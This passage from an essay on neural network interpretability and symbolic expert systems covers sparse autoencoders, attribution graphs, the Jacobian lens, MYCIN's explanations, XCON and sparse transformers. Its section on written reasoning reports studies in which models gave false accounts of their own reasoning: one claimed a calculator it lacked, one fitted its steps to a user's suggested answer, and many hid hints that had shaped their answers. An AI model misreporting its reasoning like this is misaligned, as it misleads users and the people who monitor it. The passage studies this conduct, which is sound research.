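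Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about changing a model's behaviour. Their benchmark, *AxBench* (2025), tests whether a method can make a model include a given concept in its answers while still following instructions and writing fluently. Sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines, including asking for the concept in the prompt.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that this test was unfair to autoencoders because it did not make the best use of their features. When they used labelled examples to choose and name the features, their results came close to those of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. They also found that successful steering might not need very sparse features.

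Their reply shows that the dictionaries contained better features for the job than the first test had used. But the method in the reply needed labelled examples, and the main attraction of an autoencoder was that it could work without them. If we already know the concept and have examples of it, an ordinary probe is usually simpler. In 2025, Kenny Peng and colleagues therefore recommended using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts rather than to act on known ones. The poor results on known concepts don't count directly against using autoencoders for discovery, but someone still has to check each discovery by other means.

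### Days of the week on a circle

The linear representation hypothesis treats a feature as a single direction that can be more or less active. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), by Engels and colleagues, reports features that need at least two dimensions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the days of the week lay roughly on a circle, as did those for the months.

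Placing the days of the week on a circle makes it easy to calculate with them. If Monday is at (1, 0) and each day is about 51 degrees further around, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday is at (−0.22, 0.97). Adding two days means turning any point by 103 degrees, which takes Monday to Wednesday and Saturday to Monday, so the network needs no special rule for the end of the week. The first number alone doesn't always identify the day, since it is the same for Tuesday and Sunday.

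Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used these circles to answer questions about which day or month comes a given time after another. The circles also seemed to represent time as continuous, so that a point between two days could stand for a time between them.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes the picture of a ring. Its appendix examines nearly 50,000 passages that end with the name of a day, to find out why some of their activations fall between two days. The passage might move the activation around the ring, perhaps because it concerns late Monday night, or it might shift the activations for all the days in the same way. To tell these apart, the researchers replaced the last word of each passage with each of the seven days in turn and compared the results. If the activations for all the days shift together, one that falls between Monday and Tuesday need not represent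 a time between them.

Engels and colleagues found their circles by using sparse autoencoders and looking for groups of features that belonged together. An autoencoder can represent a circle with several directions, for example one for each day of the week, but this obscures the order of the days. There are also many equally good ways to place a few directions around a circle, which could be one reason dictionaries trained from different starting points differ.

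### Are these parts found or imposed?

The network limits which descriptions will work. If the one-layer model had not distinguished Arabic script from other text, no dictionary could have contained a feature that detected it so reliably and whose removal made the model worse at predicting Arabic. But many descriptions fit within those limits, and which one we get depends on the method. Whether a dictionary describes a French contract with one feature or two depends on its size, the sparsity penalty, and sometimes the random initialization.

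In Haugeland's puzzle, the fifteen marks were already separate, so a reader only had to work out what they meant. An autoencoder has to determine both the marks and their meanings. Two dictionaries can share less than half their features and still both give reasonable readings. This suggests that how a dictionary divides concepts into units is largely a choice, even though the distinctions it captures are often real.

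A particular feature can still meet Harding's criteria. The feature for errors in code carried information about errors, and changing it altered Claude's answers. When the researchers pushed it below zero, Claude treated faulty code as correct, as we would expect if the activations now misrepresented the code. But they used strengths far outside the normal range. A better test would be to find ordinary programs on which the feature is wrong and check whether Claude makes the corresponding mistake.

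Such a test can succeed even if the dictionary is incomplete and another dictionary would divide the activations differently. Showing that a model has no representation of a concept is much harder. A search through 34 million features might fail to find one for lying because the model doesn't represent lying, because the dictionary missed it, or because the method split it among features with other names.

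## Whether the steps we can see produce the answer

Changing a feature, such as the one for errors in code, can show that it affects a model's answers, but an explanation must also cover what happens between the question and the answer. In "What Is Mind Design?", Haugeland argued that a system reasons explicitly only if it reaches its solutions through the steps it shows. He wrote that it would be "a kind of fraud" to find the answer some other way and add the steps afterwards.

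When a symbolic program lists the rules it applied, as some expert systems could, those rules normally produced its answer. Language models are harder to judge. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought, and companies train reasoning models to do this at length.

A model runs again after each token, with its own text as input, so a result it has written down can affect the answer. But each run also involves steps in the activations that never appear in the text, and these might produce the answer by themselves. Examining the activations therefore helps us tell whether the written steps matter.

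### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps a model takes inside a single run (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025, *Circuit Tracing*). They first train a replacement for the model's feed-forward blocks. Like a sparse autoencoder, the replacement activates a few features from a long list, but it predicts a block's output from the activations that enter it. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The largest replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features.

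The replacement is only approximate. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts, which excluded those on which the original was very confident. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add a correction for the remaining errors and copy the original's attention patterns. The corrected version gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but the correction guarantees this, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

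With the attention patterns fixed, the effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight between them. Suppose a feature for Texas has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6 to a feature that promotes the answer "Austin", and a feature for naming capitals has an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.5 to the same target. The target receives 1.2 from the Texas feature and 0.5 from the capitals feature, for a total of 1.7. An attribution graph maps all such links for one prompt, from the input tokens to the output.

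Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links. A program removes the least influential features, which typically cuts the number of features by a factor of ten and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links can still remain, so the researchers group related features by hand.

They treated the resulting graph as a hypothesis and tested it by strengthening or suppressing groups of features in the original model. They chose and labeled the groups before seeing the results. Their method of changing the features guaranteed that some effects on other features would match the graph, so they gave the most weight to effects on the model's output.

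### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have reached that answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it could have used a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

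The graph contained both routes. In the longer one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave completions that weren't capitals.

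They then replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and looked for the features that represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model has a step that takes a state and finds its capital, and this step works on whichever state is represented at that point. Arora and colleagues later experimented with individual units in a different model and found that suppressing a Texas group also changed the answer, which supports the same conclusion.

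The graph also had direct positive links from Dallas to Austin. The swap shows that changing the state can override this shortcut, but it doesn't show how much each route contributed to the original answer. The researchers also suppressed features by setting them to negative multiples of their normal values, a stronger change than removing them. If the model had explained that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, it would have described one route it used and left out the other.

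### Adding 36 and 59

When people add 36 and 59 on paper, they usually add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add the tens. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used a different method. One path estimated the sum at roughly 92, using features for adding something near 36 to something near 60. Another path used only the last digits. In that path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

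The researchers tested the paths separately. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The estimate was intact, but the last digit was now what adding 9 to 9 would give. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 9, however, the model answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 would give a last digit of 2. The results therefore support the division into two paths more strongly than an exact account of how the model gets the last digit.

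The last-digit feature also worked outside arithmetic problems. It was active when the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1995, which is 36 added to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, so its last digit comes from adding 6 and 9. Replacing the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. The feature therefore performs a general step rather than just recalling the answer to one problem.

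Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word, then asked how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph they computed for the answer in this conversation contained the same features as before. The reply was partly right, since the model had combined 6 and 9 to get the last digit. For the tens, though, the graph showed a rough estimate rather than carrying.

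This case fails Haugeland's condition because, after giving the answer, the model described steps it hadn't used. "Fraud" suggests an intention to mislead, which the experiment doesn't show. Lindsey and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text but learned to add through weight changes that made its predictions more accurate. Nothing in this training required the model's explanation to match its method.

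### What the graphs leave out

These are two of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

Attention causes many of the failures. A graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it shows what information moved between positions in the text but not why. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question, but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, which is the step we most want to see.

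Graphs also normally show only active features, although an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. For example, the model has features that promote saying it can't answer, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invented a fact about someone, we might need to know why these features were inactive. The corrections for the replacement's errors also leave part of the answer unexplained, because they influence other features but have no readable meaning.

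Even the readable features may not correspond to the steps we have in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, but found none. So promoting the word "during", which looks like one step, involved different features on different prompts. The researchers grouped features by hand, which hides this variation.

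The replacement model may also reach the same result as the original by a different mechanism. When the researchers made matching changes to both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. A successful intervention on the original model is therefore good evidence for the step it tests. If a step is missing from the graph, that is only weak evidence that the original model doesn't take it.

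### Comparing written reasoning with the graph

Lindsey and colleagues also used graphs to check three short pieces of written reasoning. In one, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as its text said. When the researchers changed the answer the user suggested, the model still computed the root as 8 and reached the correct answer. This meets Haugeland's condition, at least for the step they traced.

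The other two problems required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly. In one, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation and suggested that the model had guessed, but the researchers couldn't rule out a calculation that their method had missed.

In the last case, the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. The model's next step after finding the cosine would be to multiply it by 5. The graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8 and then presenting 0.8 as the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning consistently ended at the new one.

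Here the written steps came before the answer, and the model may well have used 0.8 when it wrote the next line. The reasoning is still misleading because the target determined the steps, but they are written as if they were a way of finding the target. So the text can come before the answer, and the answer can even depend on it, without the text giving the real reason for the answer.

### Tests with planted hints

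Graphs take a lot of work and often fail, so most tests of written reasoning look only at inputs and outputs. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint. If adding the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, the hint had probably influenced the model, so they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

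Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that when hints influenced the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The six kinds of hint included a user's suggested answer, a visual pattern and information in the question's metadata. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so length did not indicate completeness. Further training that rewarded correct answers improved disclosure modestly, but the improvement levelled off.

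The test detects one kind of omission. A model's written reasoning may rule out two of four options, and the model may then use a hint to choose between the remaining two. Its text would accurately describe one cause of the answer but leave out another. A model that mentions the hint may still misdescribe the rest of its reasoning.

The rates also depend on the model and the test. Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young tested 12 openly available reasoning models with the six kinds of hint and found disclosure rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

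Even with the same models and answers, the result depends on how researchers decide what counts as disclosure. In a companion study, Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints in which a user suggested an answer, one comparison found that agreement between methods was barely better than chance. A difference of a few points between two models may therefore mean very little.

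Young also searched for keywords that acknowledge a hint. They appeared in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning texts, but in only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young interprets this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. The difference shows that reading only the final answer misses a lot, but it is weaker evidence of suppression, because final answers are usually brief and leave out most of the reasoning, whether or not it involves a hint.

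The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether it is shorter, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and if the model would have answered yes in either case, the arguments don't explain its answers. Reasoning models did better but were still not entirely faithful.

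A more direct test of Haugeland's condition is to alter the written steps and see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. The effect on the answers varied considerably by task, so the same model can meet the condition on one task and fail it on another.

### Do harder tasks force the steps into the text?

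One objection to the hint experiments is that they make written reasoning look less useful than it is. A model can copy a suggested answer without working anything out, and can do so without mentioning the suggestion. On a harder task, it may have to write down intermediate results to reach the answer, because a single run passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence. Writing a result down lets the next run start from that result.

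Researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, argued in 2025 that written reasoning may be highly informative despite being "unfaithful". A record that leaves out some internal steps may still be enough for someone monitoring a model for a particular kind of behaviour, if the model can't carry out that behaviour without writing about it. How far this helps depends on how much a model can do without writing.

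Later work at Anthropic gives some idea. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method called the Jacobian lens, which looks for words that a model's activations make it more likely to say, either now or later in the text. Let h be the activations at one layer and position, and h′ the activations in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The researchers calculate how small changes in h would change h′ and average the results over a thousand texts:

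J = average of ∂h′/∂h.

If we multiply a new set of activations by J and pass the result through the model's normal output step, we get a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones these activations typically promote, even if the model never outputs them in this case.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 questions that each had one unspoken intermediate step. The swap produced the matching new answer in 54 percent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 percent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

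The swap might have worked because the direction for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17 percent, which suggests that the model represented the animal before it worked out the number of legs.

The lens also showed a calculation with more than one hidden step. Opus 4.5 correctly completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, without writing any intermediate steps. In the lens, 21 reached the top of the list first, 42 followed about eight percent of the network's depth later, and 49 came only in the last layers. If every dependent step takes that much of the network, a calculation with dozens of them wouldn't fit into one run. This supports the reply about harder tasks. But a calculation like this is clearly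 not hard enough that the model has to write out the steps, and a more capable model may be able to do still more without writing.

### Readable steps that the model doesn't use

In some of the same experiments, a concept was readable in the model's activations but played no part in its answer. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and used the lens's directions to replace "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model then said French when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when someone had inserted a French sentence.

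The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks. The swap shows that the model didn't rely on this representation to continue in Spanish, though it must have used information about the language in some other form. Someone who only read the activations might conclude that the model did rely on it.

In other tasks, the model used information that didn't appear in the lens. It could continue a passage with line breaks at roughly the right width, but no number for the width showed up. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65, but the same swap didn't affect where the model broke its lines.

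Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this difference to the one between thoughts people can describe and the processing that keeps people upright. The comparison is useful if it is limited to what each kind of representation does. The model can apparently use some of its representations both to answer questions about a concept and to reason with it, while other processing works without them.

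A representation can also be large without being important. The researchers averaged activations over prompts that implied the same unspoken concept, then split the result into a part that the lens's directions could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer to the expected one on 61 percent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so on 28 percent, which fell to 6 percent when the researchers stopped the remainder from affecting the first part. A probe could identify the concept from the remainder, but the model mostly used the first part to reason.

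The lens has a direction only for concepts that are single tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete. In a broader test, they swapped countries, months, animals and number words in 16 kinds of question, and only 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer. Swaps of number words worked poorly, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in a form the lens doesn't capture. *J-Space*, a post on the Hugging Face website, describes an attempt to reproduce a small example on an open model, but the main results come from Anthropic's models.

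### When a network meets Haugeland's condition

The square root problem meets the condition for the step that the researchers traced, and the Dallas and spider questions come close. In those two, changing an intermediate concept changed the answer as the steps predict, but the researchers revealed the steps, and the model gave only its answer. The description of carrying the 1 fails the condition, as do the reference to a calculator and the cosine that the model chose to fit the user's answer. Reasoning that leaves out a decisive hint fails as a full account, even if some of its steps are genuine.

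Long written reasoning can meet the condition if changing a written result changes what follows in the appropriate way and the text doesn't hide what the conclusion depended on. Suppose a model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before it adds the tens, and its answer changes from 95 to 105 if someone changes the 1 to a 2. The model has then used carrying to find the sum, even if it got the 15 from a feature that works like an entry in an addition table. Most adults also use carrying while recalling 6 + 9 from memory.

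In a case like this, the model reasons explicitly at the level of the text, while the network produces each line by a process that the text doesn't describe. This fits Haugeland's view that one physical object can be different machines at different levels of description. But according to GOFAI, all the reasoning behind intelligent behaviour is symbol manipulation, including the part we aren't aware of. A model that writes out the step of carrying the 1 but estimates the sum internally only partly supports that claim.

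## Systems built to have readable parts

Researchers use sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs to look for readable parts in networks that nobody designed to have any. Another approach is to build a system with readable parts from the start. Symbolic programs normally had them, and researchers have recently trained some networks to have them too. Symbolic programs are a good test of whether people who can identify a system's parts will understand the system, because people worked with some of these programs for years and wrote down what went wrong.

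### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

MYCIN was an expert system from the 1970s that advised doctors on bacterial infections. It stored most of its medical knowledge as if-then rules. Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations* how it used these rules to explain its reasoning.

During a consultation, MYCIN asked the doctor questions, and the doctor could type WHY instead of answering. In one example, the question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. MYCIN replied that this would help determine the category of the organism, and printed rule 37. The rule has four conditions:

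1. The organism is gram-negative, meaning that it doesn't keep the dye in a standard laboratory test.
2. It is shaped like a rod.
3. It is facultative, meaning that it can grow with or without oxygen.
4. The patient did not catch the infection in hospital.

If all four conditions hold, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*, and weak evidence (0.1) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. MYCIN listed the first three as already established, so the doctor could see that only the fourth was missing.

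Typing WHY again moved one step up the chain of reasoning. MYCIN needed the category to identify the organism, and it printed rule 3, which links the two. Typing HOW moved down the chain. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established that the organism was facultative, it cited rule 27, which gave that conclusion a certainty of 0.8. When asked how it had established that the organism was gram-negative, it cited the doctor's answer to question 11.

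MYCIN carried certainties from one rule to the next. It multiplied the lowest certainty among a rule's conditions by the certainty attached to each of the rule's conclusions. If the doctor was sure of every condition except "facultative", which had a certainty of 0.8, rule 37 supported Enterobacteriaceae with a certainty of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and *Pseudomonas* with 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

MYCIN could give these answers partly because it kept a record of every goal it pursued, the rules it tried for that goal, and the condition that made each unsuccessful rule fail. All its rules were also built from a library of 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so the same procedure could translate any rule into English. Because the rules MYCIN printed were the ones it had used, it met Haugeland's condition that a system reach its answers through the steps it shows.

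### The reasons the rules left out

William Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, tried to use its rules to teach medical students. In a 1983 article, later reprinted as *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, he reported that the rules left out much of what a student needed to know. He had expected the project to be straightforward because the rules came from experts and MYCIN could already explain its conclusions.

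His main example was a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN's rules contained nothing about bones or teeth. The program could print the rule to explain why it needed the patient's age, but it couldn't explain why the rule was right. Wallis and Shortliffe give another example, a rule for combining two antibiotics. Each drug makes the other more effective against serious *Pseudomonas* infections, but the rule omits this reason for combining them.

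The rules also left out the reasons for their order. Under one rule, certain organisms may be the cause if a patient has bacterial meningitis and is taking steroids. MYCIN checked for meningitis before checking whether the infection was bacterial, because the rule's author had listed the conditions that way. It also tried the rules themselves in the order people had entered them. If a student asked why MYCIN had considered alcoholism before steroids, the correct answer would be that rule 535 comes before rule 543, which wouldn't help the student learn medicine.

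Even within a rule, conditions that looked alike could have different purposes. One rule applied to patients who were over 17 and alcoholic. The age condition had no medical significance and only kept MYCIN from asking whether a child was an alcoholic. The rules also did not include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they followed, they often couldn't, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. This suggests that the experts hadn't left out steps merely through carelessness. Clancey also doubted that adding the missing steps would improve MYCIN's diagnoses. A doctor usually can't observe how an organism entered the body and works it out from the diagnosis, so the best rules for reaching a diagnosis may be poor at explaining the disease.

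It is also hard to say when an explanation is complete. A full account of the tetracycline rule would soon get into the theory of chemical bonds, yet most people are satisfied once they hear about the drug's effect on teeth. Clancey thought an explanation satisfies us when it connects with something we already know, but a satisfying explanation can still be false. Medical students used to learn that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Research has discredited this explanation, though it still works as a memory aid.

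In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) wrote that in the 1970s his group had thought of such explanations as objective records of why a rule is correct. By 1993 he saw them as rationales produced after the fact, which help people understand why someone wrote a rule and how to improve it but do not prove the rule correct.

### What happened as XCON grew

MYCIN's rules didn't include the reasons behind them, but a person could at least follow a chain of them. The computer company Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) came to use an expert system with thousands of rules. DEC let customers choose each part of their computers, so someone had to check that every order was complete and work out where each part would go. John McDermott, of Carnegie Mellon University, began building the system for this task in 1978. He called it R1, and DEC later called it XCON.

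A typical rule had eight conditions. It applied when XCON was placing modules in a box, had chosen a particular kind of terminal interface, enough slots were free, and the interface had no panel space yet. The rule then made XCON check for panel space. Configuring an order took about a thousand steps.

| Date | Approximate number of rules |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 |
| September 1979 | 750 |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | 500 |
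| December 1980 | 850 |
| About 1981, when DEC took over maintenance | 1,000 |
| 1983 | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

The first four figures come from John McDermott's *The Formative Years*, the next two from Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, and the last from Soloway and colleagues' *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987).

At first, separate rules helped a great deal. In late 1979, six experts checked XCON's work on 50 orders and found twelve mistakes, all easy to fix. When McDermott's group later added major new abilities, they hardly had to change the existing rules.

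But adding rules one at a time also made the program harder to read. McDermott found many cases where several rules did what one rule could have done, and others where the program did something easy in a roundabout way. The 1980 rewrite removed about 300 rules and added about 50. He thought such clutter was likely whenever people built a program piece by piece, and that more rewrites would be needed.

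To know when an XCON rule would apply, a maintainer had to know which more specific rules existed as well as what the rule itself said. If the conditions of two rules were met, and one rule used all the same data as the other plus some more, XCON applied the more specific rule. A new rule could therefore apply in cases that an old rule used to handle, even though nobody had edited the old rule.

By 1987, according to Soloway and colleagues, about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. The system still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing a successor in it.

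Some of this work came from changes in DEC's products rather than from rules that were hard to follow. Wright (1993) cites the company's estimate that 40 to 50 percent of the product knowledge in the system changed each year. Any program for the job would have needed the same updates, and DEC's earlier attempts with conventional software had failed. Still, XCON as a whole did not stay easy to change, even though people could translate each of its if-then rules into English.

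### What a symbol's name proves

People could read these rules partly because the symbols had English names. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott, who later criticized the GOFAI label, warned his colleagues against relying on such names. A researcher who calls the main part of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needs to show. McDermott advised calling it "G0034" and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it understood something. He called such names "wishful mnemonics", a term the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later borrowed.

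One of MYCIN's rules says that if an organism is gram-negative and round, it is probably *Neisseria*. If we replace the names with arbitrary symbols, the rule becomes "if G1 is G2 and G3 is G4, then G5 is G6, with certainty 0.8". As long as we replace them everywhere, the program makes exactly the same inferences. But readers can no longer use their knowledge of bacteria to interpret the rule, and that knowledge was never in the program. A doctor who reads "*E. coli*" knows that it is a bacterium that lives in the gut, and may assume that MYCIN has this information too.

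But the names aren't arbitrary. Doctors entered laboratory results under them and chose drugs based on the conclusions, and the advice would have been useless if "gram-negative" had stood for something else. Evidence for a symbol's meaning comes from how the system uses it and how that use relates to the world, as with the fifteen marks in Haugeland's puzzle. The English name is a hypothesis about this use. It can be right about the cases the program handles and still lead readers to think the program contains much more knowledge than it does.

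### Seeing how a model works and catching its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when they can see inside a model, which MYCIN and XCON don't show directly. They ran a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. They argued that researchers can't measure interpretability itself and can only vary things that might affect it, such as the number of inputs a model uses, and measure what people then do.

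The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model, which multiplied each fact about an apartment by a fixed number and added up the results. Each participant saw a model that used either two facts or eight, and saw either the numbers inside it or only its prediction. The researchers measured how well people could predict the model's output, how far their own estimates differed from it, and whether they noticed when the model made a large mistake.

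People who could see inside the two-input model were best at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely than other participants did. People who could see inside a model were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers thought the extra information had probably overloaded them.

Someone can understand how a model calculates a price and still not notice that the price is wrong. Suppose a model adds $200,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. It values a 500-square-foot apartment at $700,000 with one bathroom and $1.1 million with three. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but to see that the second price is absurd, they have to stop checking it and think about what it would be like to live in a tiny apartment with three bathrooms.

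The participants were members of the public doing a short task, so the result may not apply to engineers who study a model for months. But it does show that making a model's workings visible doesn't always help people catch its errors. People can also learn to predict what a model will do without learning to judge whether it is right.

### Transformers with most connections removed

In an ordinary transformer, each unit connects to many others, so it's hard even to tell which parts work together. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained.

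The cat and dog example suggests why limiting a network's connections might help. A later unit needed one connection to read "cat" when each animal had its own unit, but two after the rotation. A limit on connections could therefore lead training to align concepts with individual units.

The models learned to predict Python code. To find the parts responsible for a simple task, the researchers removed as many units as they could, by fixing each at its average activation, while keeping the model good at the task. They call the remaining units and their connections a circuit. Averaged over the tasks, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

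One task was to close a piece of quoted text in Python with the same kind of mark that opened it, which may be single or double. The circuit does this in three steps:

1. An early layer produces two signals at each quotation mark. One is active for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. At the end of the text, an attention component uses the first signal to find the opening mark, passing over the words in between, and copies the second signal from it.
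3. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

This is as easy to follow as one of MYCIN's rules, although nobody wrote it. For another task, understanding the circuit helped the researchers predict an error. The model had to close either one list or two, depending on whether the list was inside another. Its circuit detected opening brackets and averaged this signal over the preceding text. The researchers therefore expected a long list to dilute the signal and mislead the model, and it did. The successful prediction is stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible label, because it could have failed.

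The sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to perform as well as ordinary models. For a model of a given size, removing more weights made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Commercial language models are far larger.

They also tried to use the method to study an existing, ordinary model. They trained a sparse model along with simple conversions, called bridges, between its activations and those of the ordinary model. The training aimed to keep text predictions good even when layers from the two models were combined. If this worked well enough, researchers could find a concept in the sparse model and change the corresponding activations in the ordinary one. They described these results as preliminary.

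Follow-up work in 2026 has looked more closely at small models rather than at larger ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether each nonzero weight has its own meaning. It examines a coding model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and an ordinary model trained on simple stories, and an ordinary model with 70 million parameters. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models were interpretable, far more than in the ordinary ones.

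The paper also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable, which makes the overall share of interpretable weights less impressive. If 999 weights in a thousand are zero, that share is at least 99.9 percent even if no one has explained any of the nonzero weights. The share of nonzero weights that are interpretable is more informative. But one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so explaining it for one kind of text may not be enough.

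### Concept bottlenecks

Gao and colleagues had to work out what the parts of their circuits meant. In a concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, the designers choose the meanings in advance. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes such a model as two functions, one after the other:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Some models are built in two parts. The first part turns an input, such as a photograph of a bird, into a value for each concept on a list, such as "red wings" or "hooked beak". The second predicts the answer, here the species, from those values alone. People label the training examples with both the concepts and the answer. If the model mistakes a brown wing for a red one, a person can correct that value and see whether the predicted species changes.

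The middle layer is a local code in which every unit has a name, but the names don't always settle what the units mean. The units' values are usually probabilities, and these can carry information that the names don't cover, which researchers call leakage.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) discusses an example in which a model has to say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. Suppose the only concepts are "is a three" and "is a four". An 8 and a 9 are neither, so the correct values are (0, 0) for both, and nothing in them shows which digit is odd. But an 8 looks a little like a 3, and a 9 can look a little like a 4. The first part of the model might give them these values:

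| Digit | Is a three | Is a four |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

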